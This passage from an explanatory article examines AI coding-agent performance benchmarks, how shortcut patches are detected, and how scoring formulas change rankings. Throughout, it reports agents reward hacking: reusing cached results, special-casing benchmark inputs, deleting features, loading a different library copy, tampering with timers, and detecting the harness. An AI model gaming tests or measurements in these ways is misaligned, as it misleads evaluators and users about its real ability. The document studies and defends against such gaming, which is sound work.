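On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the version of Deng and colleagues' agent that received only timings as feedback reached 95% of the human speedup on 62% of the tasks. A model judge then flagged 18 of these patches as shortcuts, which lowered the share to 44%. Fourteen of the 18 saved results or other data between calls. One saved the formatted versions of six pandas tables that the workload formatted repeatedly.

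SWE-fficiency's harness starts a new process for each timing, which clears anything the program saved during the previous one. But a single timing can include several calls, so a patch can save the answer from the first call and reuse it for the rest. When Deng and colleagues timed only the first call and ran the agent again, the number of flagged patches fell from 18 to 3. The agent then scored 49% with the flagged patches and 46% without them. The original run scored a similar 44% without its flagged patches, so preventing the reuse and excluding the flagged patches gave similar estimates of the agent's real ability.

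Other patches fit the particular data that the suite uses. In a task about printing large arrays, the agent added a fast path that formats only the first and last rows. The fast path applies only to very large arrays, such as those in the workload, so the repository's tests never run it.

A patch can also save time by dropping a feature. Shetty and Jain describe a GSO task on Pydantic, a library that checks data against declared types. Creating a new type was slow because Pydantic looked up which part of the program was creating it and registered the type there. A Gemini model deleted the registration. Creating a type became almost instant, but programs could no longer save objects of that type to a file, and none of the tests covered this.

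Finally, a patch can interfere with the measurement. In a GSO task on NumPy, OpenAI's o3 made the performance tests load a different copy of the library, so they never ran the code that o3 was supposed to speed up. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reported a speedup of 5.1, of which 4.7 came from its changes to the timing program.

### GSO's HackDetector

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain added a model judge called HackDetector to GSO, using GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. For each patch, the judge receives the tests, the human fix, the agent's patch and a short rubric for telling real improvements from shortcuts. It reviews this material several times independently, giving a verdict and reasons each time, and the majority verdict is final. The share of votes for that verdict serves as the confidence level, so four votes out of five would give 80%.

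HackDetector labelled an average of 30% of attempts as shortcuts across the models examined. Shortcuts that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, so the tests caught only about two fifths of the shortcuts. For o3, shortcuts that passed the tests made up as high as 30% of attempts.

Under GSO's 95% threshold, the rate fell to between 1% and 5%. Even so, removing the flagged patches moved o3 from second place to sixth in the ranking, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth.

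Shetty and Jain take the fall to 1–5% as evidence that most shortcuts are crude tricks that fail a strict threshold. They may be right, but their rates are shares of all attempts, and few patches of any kind reached the threshold in 2025, so shortcuts can make up a much larger share of successes. Deng and colleagues applied a similar detector to OpenHands with Kimi K2, which had reached the threshold on 10 of GSO's 102 tasks. The detector rejected six of the ten, which is 60% of the successes but only 6% of all tasks. With GPT-5.1 in the same agent, it rejected one of 21 successes.

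### How accurate is the judge?

Shetty and Jain tuned the judge and its rubric by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. That should reduce false alarms, but it reveals little about the shortcuts the judge missed. To find those, they would have to check patches the judge had passed, and they don't describe doing so.

Missed shortcuts could change the estimate considerably. Suppose 70 of every 100 attempts pass the correctness tests and the judge flags 18 of the 70. If the judge misses 20% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest patches, the true number of shortcuts is about 19, because the errors nearly cancel. If it misses half of the shortcuts and wrongly flags the same share of honest patches, the true number is about 32.

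Majority voting helps only with errors that vary from one verdict to the next. If five verdicts were independent and each were right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But verdicts from one model on the same patch are not independent, and voting can't correct a misunderstanding that affects all five.

There is evidence that judges share such misunderstandings. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested judges on 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them without a shortcut. A language model wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them. The three best judges agreed with one another on 91% of the transcripts, and repeated runs of the same judge agreed on 90%. Yet the best one, GPT-5.2, had a detection score of only 45% when it saw one transcript at a time.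 (The score, called F1, counts both misses and false alarms, and a perfect judge would get 100%.)

The judges were better at spotting mechanical shortcuts, such as altered tests, than shortcuts they could recognize only by understanding the purpose of the task. They sometimes excused a shortcut because the user in the transcript had accepted it or because the agent had disclosed it. GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% when it could compare several transcripts. This is encouraging for GSO, where the judge can compare the agent's patch with the human fix.

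A judge given too little information can do worse than random guessing. In a *BenchShield* (2026) experiment, a judge given the task, the agent's transcript and the recorded result was right only 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the shortcuts and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. HackDetector should do better because it is also given the tests, which show what a patch would have to exploit. Judges still need to be checked against people, even when they agree with each other. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but in a small check each matched the human label in only 19 of the 25 clear cases.

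Outsiders could now check HackDetector themselves, since Shetty and colleagues have published GSO's evaluation logs and transcripts since December 2025.

### PERFOPT-Bench

PERFOPT-Bench, from July 2026, includes a search for shortcuts in its scoring. Cui and colleagues had a language model propose more than 180 categories of performance problem and turn them into tasks. The bottlenecks the model added to the programs include poor compiler settings, calculations that don't use the processor's vector instructions, and data layouts that make poor use of the cache. A trial agent attempted the tasks, and the model made the easy ones harder until the agent solved about 45%. A systems optimization expert then chose 12 of the roughly 28 remaining tasks. The programs include a database, a text-search engine and a climate model, and their median length is about 15,000 lines.

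The agent receives a complaint about poor performance, the code and some test scripts, but not the hidden correctness tests. Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of a model and agent software:

| Agent | Model | Tasks won | Average speedup | Tasks with a valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 8.2 | 12 |
| OpenCode | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 12 |
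| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 12 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.1 | 0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| OpenCode | Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 5.7 | 12 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0 | 3.1 | 12 |

The averages are geometric means, and a tie counts as half a win. No combination won more than a third of the tasks. GLM-5.1 won no tasks but has the highest average because its two missing results are on tasks where no agent exceeded a speedup of 2.3. On the nine tasks where both have a valid result, GPT-5.5 in OpenCode averages 13.7 and GLM-5.1 averages 9.8.

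These figures come after an audit. In the first round, some speedups were far larger than normal optimization could explain. An automated screen flagged suspicious runs, and the researchers examined their test results, timing logs, code and transcripts. A performance expert judged the borderline cases. They found seven shortcuts in four tasks, six by agents with GPT-5.5 and one by an agent with Kimi K2.6. In most of the seven, the program produced the expected answers without doing the intended work. In one case, the agent left the final test code alone but studied how it ran the program, then rewrote the program to suit those exact conditions.

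Cui and colleagues conclude that "raw speedup is unsafe as a benchmark score". For example, OpenCode with GPT-5.5 took a shortcut on the climate model by replacing one of the files the build produced, and recorded a speedup of 110. If that result had counted, the agent's average would have risen from 9.2 to about 11.3, the highest in the table.

The researchers discarded the climate-model result, added explicit rules against shortcuts to the task descriptions, and reran the other six cases. Three of the reruns achieved speedups above 10x, and the other three ended between 1.0x and 1.2x. An agent that takes a shortcut may therefore still be capable of a real improvement.

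The audit concentrated on suspicious results, so it could have missed shortcuts that produced plausible speedups. For example, a shortcut that turned a real speedup of 3 into a measured 9 would have looked ordinary, because the largest verified speedup is about 23. Only one expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline decisions are open to interpretation.

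Another weakness is that each result in the table comes from one run. On a storage-engine task, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 achieved a speedup of 23.2 in the main experiment. A separate experiment tested whether a second session could continue the first one's work. There, it started the same task twice and reached only 1.65 and 2.39 in the first session. Cui and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is far larger than most differences between agents in the table. The table is therefore weak evidence about which agent is best, but the evidence that shortcuts occur does not depend on repeated runs.

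### Specialization and exploitation

Fitting a program to its actual use is normal engineering. In profile-guided optimization, developers record how a program typically runs and have the compiler optimize for the most common paths. The shop's fast path for one or two customers is similar, because a real checkout handles one customer at a time. But an evaluator's inputs may not matter to anyone outside the evaluation.

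Some agents' patches ran faster only when they detected that SWE-fficiency was timing them. The benchmark's harness now rejects any patch that adds this kind of check, but it allows tuning for the size or type of the input, which human developers often do. Ma and colleagues argue that an optimization should never need to check what is calling it.

That rule is sensible, but some legitimate code breaks it. Pydantic's old registration code looked up its caller for a legitimate reason, and the human fix replaced this lookup with a faster one. SWE-fficiency's checker would reject that fix because it forbids the faster function. Ma and colleagues found one human fix in their own suite that also inspects callers, for a pandas function that makes error messages easier to read.

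Cui and colleagues propose a more general criterion, under which a gain counts if the same optimization would bring a similar gain on equivalent new inputs. *SpecBench* (2026) applies much the same idea, labelling a change as reward hacking if it improves the public measurement but not the private one. Shetty and colleagues make this a requirement in GSO, instructing agents not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the example script.

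The criterion correctly rejects the saved nightly report, because the gain disappears when the sales data change. But if the shop's website shows the same product page thousands of times a day, saving the finished page would be an excellent optimization. A test that used a different page on every call would show no gain, so new inputs are equivalent only if they repeat as often as inputs do in real use.

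A patch to Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, is harder to judge. The workload rotates a shape many times and never uses the result. The agent's patch records the angle and postpones the calculation until something needs it. Deng and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the workload never triggers the calculation. The patch would still be faster with new angles. It would not be faster if the program drew the shape after every rotation, but it would save real work for a user who rotates a shape ten times before drawing it. The judgment depends on whether "equivalent" means new data or a new way of using the function.

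The criterion does not rule out a patch that GPT-5 wrote for NumPy's exponential function. The patch calculates the answers for all 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs in advance and looks them up in a table. It passes the test because it speeds up every new 16-bit input. Shetty and Jain classify it as a shortcut because it replaces a standard NumPy function with one that lacks some of the original's normal behaviour. The missing behaviour, rather than the use of a table, is a good reason to reject the patch.

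In another GSO task, testing on new inputs would probably confirm the speedup but miss an error. Hugging Face's Datasets library can fetch rows much faster if their numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sped up the check for consecutive numbers by looking at only the first, middle and last. For rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, those are 0, 2 and 4, so the program wrongly returns rows 0 to 4. Randomly chosen rows almost never form such a pattern, so someone has to construct an input to expose the error.

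The criterion helps determine whether a gain is general, but only if someone first specifies which uses count as equivalent. It cannot replace a check that the patched program still does everything it did before.

### What each defence misses

A suite can defend itself against shortcuts in several ways, each of which can also reject good patches:

| Defence | Shortcuts it can miss | Good patches it can reject |
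|---|---|---|
| Hidden workloads | Saved answers, if the hidden workload repeats its own calls | A fix for a kind of input that the hidden workloads don't use |
| New data on every call | Dropped features, altered timing | A cache that would help real users |
| Model judge | Errors that only someone who knows the code would notice | Unusual but valid techniques, such as tables of precomputed answers |
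| Human audit | Shortcuts in results that nobody examined | Specialization that the reviewer considers excessive |

Some shortcuts passed GSO's hidden workloads. The detector that Deng and colleagues used rejected five of PerfAgent's 45 successes on GSO with GPT-5.1. PerfAgent times only the first call when it gives the agent feedback, so the agent has less reason to save answers for later calls. Even so, the detector rejected 14 of PerfAgent's 46 successes with Kimi K2 on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

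Suites for graphics-processor programs go further in changing the data. The harness in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) moves the inputs to a new memory address before every call, so a program can't use the address to recognize old data. It also checks for tampering with the timer. *CANN Bench* (2026), a suite for specialized AI chips, gives credit for speed only if it can detect the submitted program running on the chip. These measures make particular shortcuts impossible or useless, which is more reliable than having a judge recognize them afterwards, although designers can block only the shortcuts they think of.

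In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared hidden tests with model judges. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten. They treated a solution as suspect if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one.

The hidden tests raised false alarms and also missed some faulty solutions. Four of the 14 suspected solutions were honest but too slow or failed on an unusual case. Three Claude Code solutions passed every visible and hidden test by relying on a guess that happened to work. A GPT-5 judge did better. On problems with a clear specification, it missed no known reward hacking and raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that using hidden tests alongside the judge added little.

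This result is limited evidence about performance fixes. It is based on only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and the researchers assumed that nearly all solutions no method had flagged were honest. A contest solution is also a single short file, and Gabor and colleagues warn that judges probably find shortcuts harder to detect in larger projects. They cite another experiment in which judges did worse on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

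More importantly, their hidden tests check answers, while a hidden workload measures speed. The saved nightly report would pass any number of correctness tests, but a workload with new sales data would show that it was no faster. A judge that reads the code can flag the patch as suspicious but can't measure its speed. The EvilGenie experiment therefore supports adding a judge to a performance suite, but it is a poor reason to remove the hidden workloads.

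Human reviewers can settle many, but not all, of the remaining cases. The three engineers who checked the transcripts for Deshpande and colleagues agreed well but not perfectly on which ones contained a shortcut. Reviewers' time is also scarce, and both GSO and PERFOPT-Bench used it mainly on results that already looked suspicious. Some of that time would be better spent on a random sample of patches that no detector flagged. If a tenth of those patches were shortcuts, a reviewer who examined 30 and recognized every shortcut would have only a 4% chance of finding none.

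## Turning task results into one score

After the harness scores every patch, researchers combine dozens or hundreds of results into one number per agent. Their choice of formula can change which agent ranks first, even when the patches are the same.

### Four formulas and two agents

Suppose a suite has N tasks. For task i, let sᵢ be the agent's speedup over the base code and SRᵢ its speedup ratio, which compares that speedup with the human one. Let cᵢ be 1 if the patch is correct and 0 if it isn't. Four common scores are:

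```
share of tasks passed       = tasks passed ÷ N
harmonic mean of SR         = N ÷ Σ 1/max(SRᵢ, 0.001)
geometric mean speedup      = (s₁ × s₂ × ... × s_N)^(1/N)
mean share of runtime saved = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ × max(0, 1 − 1/sᵢ)
```

PerfBench and GSO report the share of tasks passed. SWE-fficiency reports the harmonic mean, PERFOPT-Bench reports the geometric mean, and Accelerate Bench reports the share of runtime saved.

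Suppose two agents attempt four tasks, each of which takes 100 seconds on the base code. Agent A matches the human speedup on three tasks but breaks a test on the fourth, so the benchmark scores the fourth patch as no change. Agent B gets half the human speedup on every task.

| Task | Human fix | Agent A | SR of A | Agent B | SR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 25 s each | 25 s each | 1 | 50 s each | 0.5 |
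| 4 | 1 s | 100 s | 0.01 | 2 s | 0.5 |

A's harmonic mean is 4 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1 + 100), or about 0.039. Raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5 would reduce the last term from 100 to 2 and raise the score to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with any gain | 75% | 100% | B |
| Share of tasks with at least 95% of human speedup | 75% | 0% | A |
| Harmonic mean of SR, floor 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.5 | B |
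| Harmonic mean of SR, floor 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Geometric mean speedup | 2.8 | 4.5 | B |
| Mean share of runtime saved | 56% | 62% | B |

On the first three tasks, A is ahead or level under every rule. The rules differ in how much the fourth task counts.

### How ten tasks can outweigh 488

Under SWE-fficiency's rule, each task adds to the sum in the denominator, and a lower sum means a better score. A patch that matches the human fix adds 1, one twice as fast as the human fix adds 0.5, and one ten times as fast adds 0.1, so beating the human fix instead of matching it lowers the sum by less than 1. But an SR of 0.01 adds 100, and a result at the floor adds 1,000. An agent that matched the human fix on 497 of the 498 tasks and scored at the floor on the last would get 498 ÷ 1,497, or about 0.33.

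Chen and colleagues measured this effect in eight public OpenHands submissions. The ten worst tasks in each submission made up 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator of its score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with an SR of 0.00134 made up 33.6% of the denominator. If the agent had matched the human fix on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

The floor of 0.001 is evidently too low to prevent this. Ma and colleagues report that agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup on average, which is easy to misread. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 0.225, but its median SR was 0.986, so on half of the tasks its patch was nearly as fast as the human fix, or faster.

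A model can do better than another on every simpler measure and still get a lower overall score. On SWE-fficiency, GPT-5.2 broke tests less often than GPT-5 (11% of tasks against 18%), slowed the code down less often (3% against 4%) and beat the human fix more often (52% against 46%), but its overall score was lower (0.148 against 0.157).

### The same submissions under different rules

The eight submissions also appear on GSO's leaderboard. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published a comparison of the two rankings, using data up to the end of April. The two leaderboards order nine of the 28 possible pairs of submissions differently. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about 14.

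To find out how much of this came from the scoring, they kept the task results fixed and changed only the formula. Scoring SWE-fficiency as GSO does, by counting the tasks on which a submission matched the human fix, reduced the disagreements from nine to six. Using the harmonic mean for both suites raised them to 11. That increase would be expected if the harmonic mean depends on a few extreme tasks, since each suite has different ones. The suites still disagree on six pairs under GSO's rule, probably because of differences between the tasks or luck in single attempts.

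They also tried a floor of 0.5 on SWE-fficiency. With this floor, the worst possible result adds only 1 more to the denominator than a match with the human fix, and the best possible result adds about 1 less.

| Model | GSO score | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency score | SWE-fficiency rank | Score with floor 0.5 | Rank with floor 0.5 | Median SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 1 | 0.155 | 3 | 0.952 | 1 | 1.006 |
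| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 2 | 0.148 | 4 | 0.944 | 2 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 3 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.904 | 3 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 4 | 0.102 | 7 | 0.888 | 4 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 5 | 0.116 | 5 | 0.767 | 7 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 6 | 0.106 | 6 | 0.818 | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 7 | 0.157 | 2 | 0.867 | 5 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 8 | 0.031 | 8 | 0.613 | 8 | 0.497 |

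Six of the eight submissions change rank, and eight of the 28 pairs switch order. The new ranking orders only three pairs differently from GSO's. This is some evidence that scoring with the higher floor measures an ability that carries over to other tasks, though there are only eight submissions and the two suites share libraries such as NumPy and pandas.

### For and against heavy penalties

The harmonic mean makes sense as a comparison of total running times. If the four example tasks are scaled so that each program runs in one second with the human fix, the human versions take 4 seconds in total, B's take 8 and A's take 103. The harmonic mean is then 4 ÷ 8 for B and 4 ÷ 103 for A. Someone who ran these programs all day would much prefer B's versions. Ma and colleagues cite literature on computer performance that recommends the harmonic mean for speedups, and Chen and colleagues agree that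 penalizing severe slowdowns is reasonable. A heavy penalty also stops an agent from offsetting a severe slowdown with many small gains.

But this total depends on an unusual mix of work. If each human version takes one second, the base version of the fourth task takes 100 seconds and those of the other three take 4 seconds each, so the fourth task takes up 100 of the original 112 seconds. If all four programs instead took 100 seconds each before the fixes, A would cut the total from 400 seconds to 175 and B to 152, a much smaller difference. Accelerate Bench would score the two agents by these runtime savings, which are 56% for A and 62% for B.

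SWE-fficiency's penalty also measures missed speedup more than harm, because the score of an empty or broken patch depends on the human speedup. On a task where the developers made the code 249,000 times as fast, an agent that changes nothing gets the floor score, which adds 999 more to the denominator than matching the developers would. On a task where the human speedup was 1.5, an agent that makes the program ten times slower has an SR of about 0.067 and adds only 14 more. Most users would mind the slowdown far more. Claude Opus 4.5 made the code slower on only about 1% of the tasks, so slowdowns can't explain all of its ten worst results.

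A floor of 0.5 goes too far the other way. If agent B had submitted four empty patches, its ratios would have been 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The floor would have raised all of them to 0.5, giving the same score B earned by halving three runtimes and cutting the fourth by 98%. No agent can score below 0.5 with this floor, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.613 is only 0.113 above the minimum. Chen and colleagues use 0.5 to show how sensitive the ranking is to the floor and don't recommend it.

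A geometric mean of the speedup ratios would be a compromise. If an agent matched the human fix on 497 tasks and scored at the floor on one, its geometric mean would be 0.986, compared with a harmonic mean of 0.33. Because one very bad result would barely lower it, the geometric mean is better for comparing typical ability but worse for anyone concerned about rare, severe failures.

### Accelerate Bench

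Liu and colleagues adapted the 32 tasks in Accelerate Bench from problems in six supercomputing competitions. The programs simulate molecules, oceans and plasmas, assemble genomes, run quantum circuits and train machine-learning models, among other things. In the competitions, such programs typically run for hours on many computers. The researchers reduced the inputs so that each task runs on four or eight processor cores with at most 32 GB of memory.

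Each agent gets one run per task, and the harness then times the base code and the agent's version alternately. The main score, Score@1, is the mean share of runtime saved across the 32 tasks, so no task can add more than about 3.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also count the tasks on which the agent's version is correct and reaches a speedup of at least 1.25x (20% of runtime saved) or 2x (50% saved).

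They published results for 16 agents in November 2026. The three GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code. The last three columns show the number of tasks out of 32.

| Model | Score@1 | Geometric mean speedup | At least 1.25x | At least 2x | At least 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 32 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 25 | 16 | 3 |
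| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40 | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Hy4-Preview | 45.2% | 2.31 | 23 | 16 | 2 |
| Hy4 | 45.0% | 2.41 | 24 | 15 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.1% | 2.28 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.7% | 2.20 | 21 | 13 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.3% | 2.20 | 22 | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 2.19 | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 | 24 | 8 | 1 |
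| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% | 1.92 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.0% | 1.98 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 2.13 | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

(Most of the researchers belong to the Tencent team that shares its name with the Hy models.)

The top two agents switch places under the geometric mean because it gives more weight to very large speedups, and Claude Opus 5.5 has more of them.

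### Why correctness no longer separates the agents

The agents' correctness rates are all between 81% and 100% and are weak predictors of the final score. GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but scored 37.9%, while Kimi K3 was correct on only 28 and scored 42.5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also correct on all 32 and scored 67.4%. The 29.5-point gap between it and GPT-6.1 Terra comes entirely from how fast their programs ran.

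Agents other than the two leading Claude models produced 412 correct programs, but 125 of these (30%) had a speedup below 1.25. A score based only on correctness would count all 412 as successes.

Missing compiler options alone don't explain the low speedups. Liu and colleagues tested a fixed set of standard build and runtime settings without changing the source code. It reached 1.25 on only one task, GROMACS, and scored 3.85% overall. When they measured agents against these better-configured programs, each score fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points.

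Across 476 runs on an earlier version of the suite, five agents avoided or reused calculations in 225, did more work in parallel in 132 and tuned the build in 40. Of the runs with parallel changes, 63% had a correct speedup of at least 1.25, compared with 48% of those with changes to the calculations. Agents chose their own techniques, so some of that difference may come from the programs they applied them to.

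### The effect of the reference

Accelerate Bench's Score@1, the share of runtime saved, ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of their speedups would, if a failed or slower program counts as a speedup of 1. That harmonic mean equals 1 ÷ (1 − Score@1). For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it is 1 ÷ 0.326, or about 3.1.

So a harmonic mean doesn't have to depend on a few tasks, but SWE-fficiency's does because it divides by the human speedup, which can be enormous. Liu and colleagues produced the same effect when they compared the results of 12 agents from the earlier version of their suite with the best speedup any of those agents had reached on each task. On one task, which solves a large system of equations, the best speedup was 89x and Kimi K3 gained nothing. With this scoring, that task alone made up about 59% of the denominator in Kimi K3's harmonic mean, and Kimi K3 fell from eleventh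 place to last.

Scoring by the share of runtime saved also reduces the influence of tasks with very large speedups. In the earlier version, two tasks, the system of equations and a text generator, supplied 22% of all points. With a logarithmic score, which adds the same credit for every doubling of speed, they would have supplied 38%. The logarithmic score also put Hy4-Preview first instead of GPT-6 Astra.

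### Variation between runs

The same agent can score differently on a second attempt because timings vary and it may find different optimizations. Liu and colleagues measured both effects. They scored 96 finished programs by GPT-6 Astra and 77 by Hy4-Preview twice more each. Score@1 had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, although the programs had not changed. Ten of the 173 programs switched between correct and incorrect. Seven of these had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three each failed to start on one run.

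Scores varied more when the agents started afresh. Over three complete runs, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. If two equally good agents each varied this much, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 3.5 to 6.2 points, so GPT-6.1 Sol's four-point lead over Hy4-Preview could easily be luck.

On the earlier version of the suite, an agent's reward on a single task varied by about 7 to 13 points between runs, while its average over 32 tasks varied by only 0.6 to 3.9. This variation largely cancels out in an average that weights tasks equally, but much less in SWE-fficiency's score, where one task can carry a third of the weight. Ma and colleagues take their stable repeat timings as proof that the differences between ranked agents are real, but they repeated the timings on the same patches rather than on new runs of the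 agents.

The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. Liu and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing 32 tasks at random from their 32, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores. In 95% of the draws, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol was between 0.1 and 18.2 points. Below the two Claude models, no agent was clearly ahead of the next one in the table. The method found a clear difference in 64 of the 120 pairs of agents.

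How researchers count interrupted runs can affect a score as much as chance does. Anthropic's safety system stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on three tasks after flagging the sessions as related to cybersecurity or biology. Liu and colleagues count these as failures, which gives a score of 59.4%. The agent scored 65.6% on the other 29 tasks. Claude Code would normally hand a flagged session to another Claude model, but the researchers' connection prevented this. The 59.4% figure is right for the model alone, but a customer with the usual setup would probably see a result closer to 65.6%.

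Repeating every run reduces the uncertainty, but researchers then have to combine the repeats. For eight agents on the earlier version, the published score uses the median of three runs on each task, so an agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds in at least two runs. Hy3 scored 11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2% in its three rounds, but its score under the median rule was 9.8%, lower than in any single round. Averaging the three rounds would have given 11.8%.

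### The best of several attempts

Shetty and colleagues define a second GSO score, Opt@K, for agents that get K attempts at each task:

```
Opt@K = tasks with at least one successful attempt out of K ÷ N
```

Two agents with the same Opt@1 can have very different values of Opt@K. Suppose one agent always solves the same 20% of tasks and no others, while another has a 20% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have an Opt@1 of 20%. With ten attempts, the first still solves 20% of the tasks, but the second solves 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, on average.

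GSO's results from 2025 were closer to the first pattern. With eight attempts, the success rates of o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from under 4% to over 12%. If every attempt had a 4% chance of success on every task, eight attempts would solve about 28% of the tasks. The successes were therefore concentrated on some tasks, and more attempts helped little with the others.

A best-of-several score is useful to someone who can generate many patches and reliably pick the best. It is misleading when evaluators pick the best patch using information that users don't have. Opt@K counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the hidden tests, but a developer choosing among patches doesn't have those tests. Choosing the fastest patch that passes the visible tests is risky, because one of the easiest ways to make code faster is to skip necessary work. If nine patches are sound and the tenth skips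 necessary work in a way the visible tests don't catch, Opt@10 counts the task as solved, but the developer may well choose the tenth.

Ten attempts cost about ten times as much to run as one, so comparing one agent's Opt@10 with another's Opt@1 is a poor way to judge which is better.

Ma and colleagues score a single attempt because maintainers can't review several versions of every pull request. They add that an agent can still try many changes within one run and submit the best. This is a fairer test of how well an agent chooses among alternatives, because it must choose with the information it has.

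### Matching the score to the decision

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing a scoring rule that fits the intended use and publishing how much each task contributes to the score. They argue that heavy penalties suit some users, while others learn more from the median speedup or the number of tasks on which an agent matches the human fix.

| Question | Suitable score | Also check |
|---|---|---|
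| Can an agent's only patch go into use without review? | Share of single attempts that are correct, faster and free of regressions | How often patches break tests or slow the code, and how badly |
| Does the agent work as well as human developers? | Share of tasks with at least 95% of human speedup, or median SR | Whether the human fixes were good |
| How much computing time would it save across many programs? | Mean share of runtime saved | How much time each program takes in practice |
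| Does it miss very large improvements? | Harmonic mean of SR | Which tasks carry the most weight |
| Which agent finds the largest speedups? | Geometric mean speedup | Shortcuts |
| Is it worth running the agent ten times? | Opt@10 compared with Opt@1 | The cost, and how to choose the best patch |

None of the four formulas is enough for patches that nobody will review, because these suites never score a broken patch below an empty one. Benchmarks have to report the rate of broken patches alongside the score, as SWE-fficiency does.

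Anyone estimating savings should also replace the equal weights with weights based on their own computing time. Suppose a company's two programs use 90 and 10 hours of computing time a week, and an agent saves 10% on the first and 80% on the second. The mean share of runtime saved is 45%, but the company saves 9 + 8 = 17 of its 100 hours.
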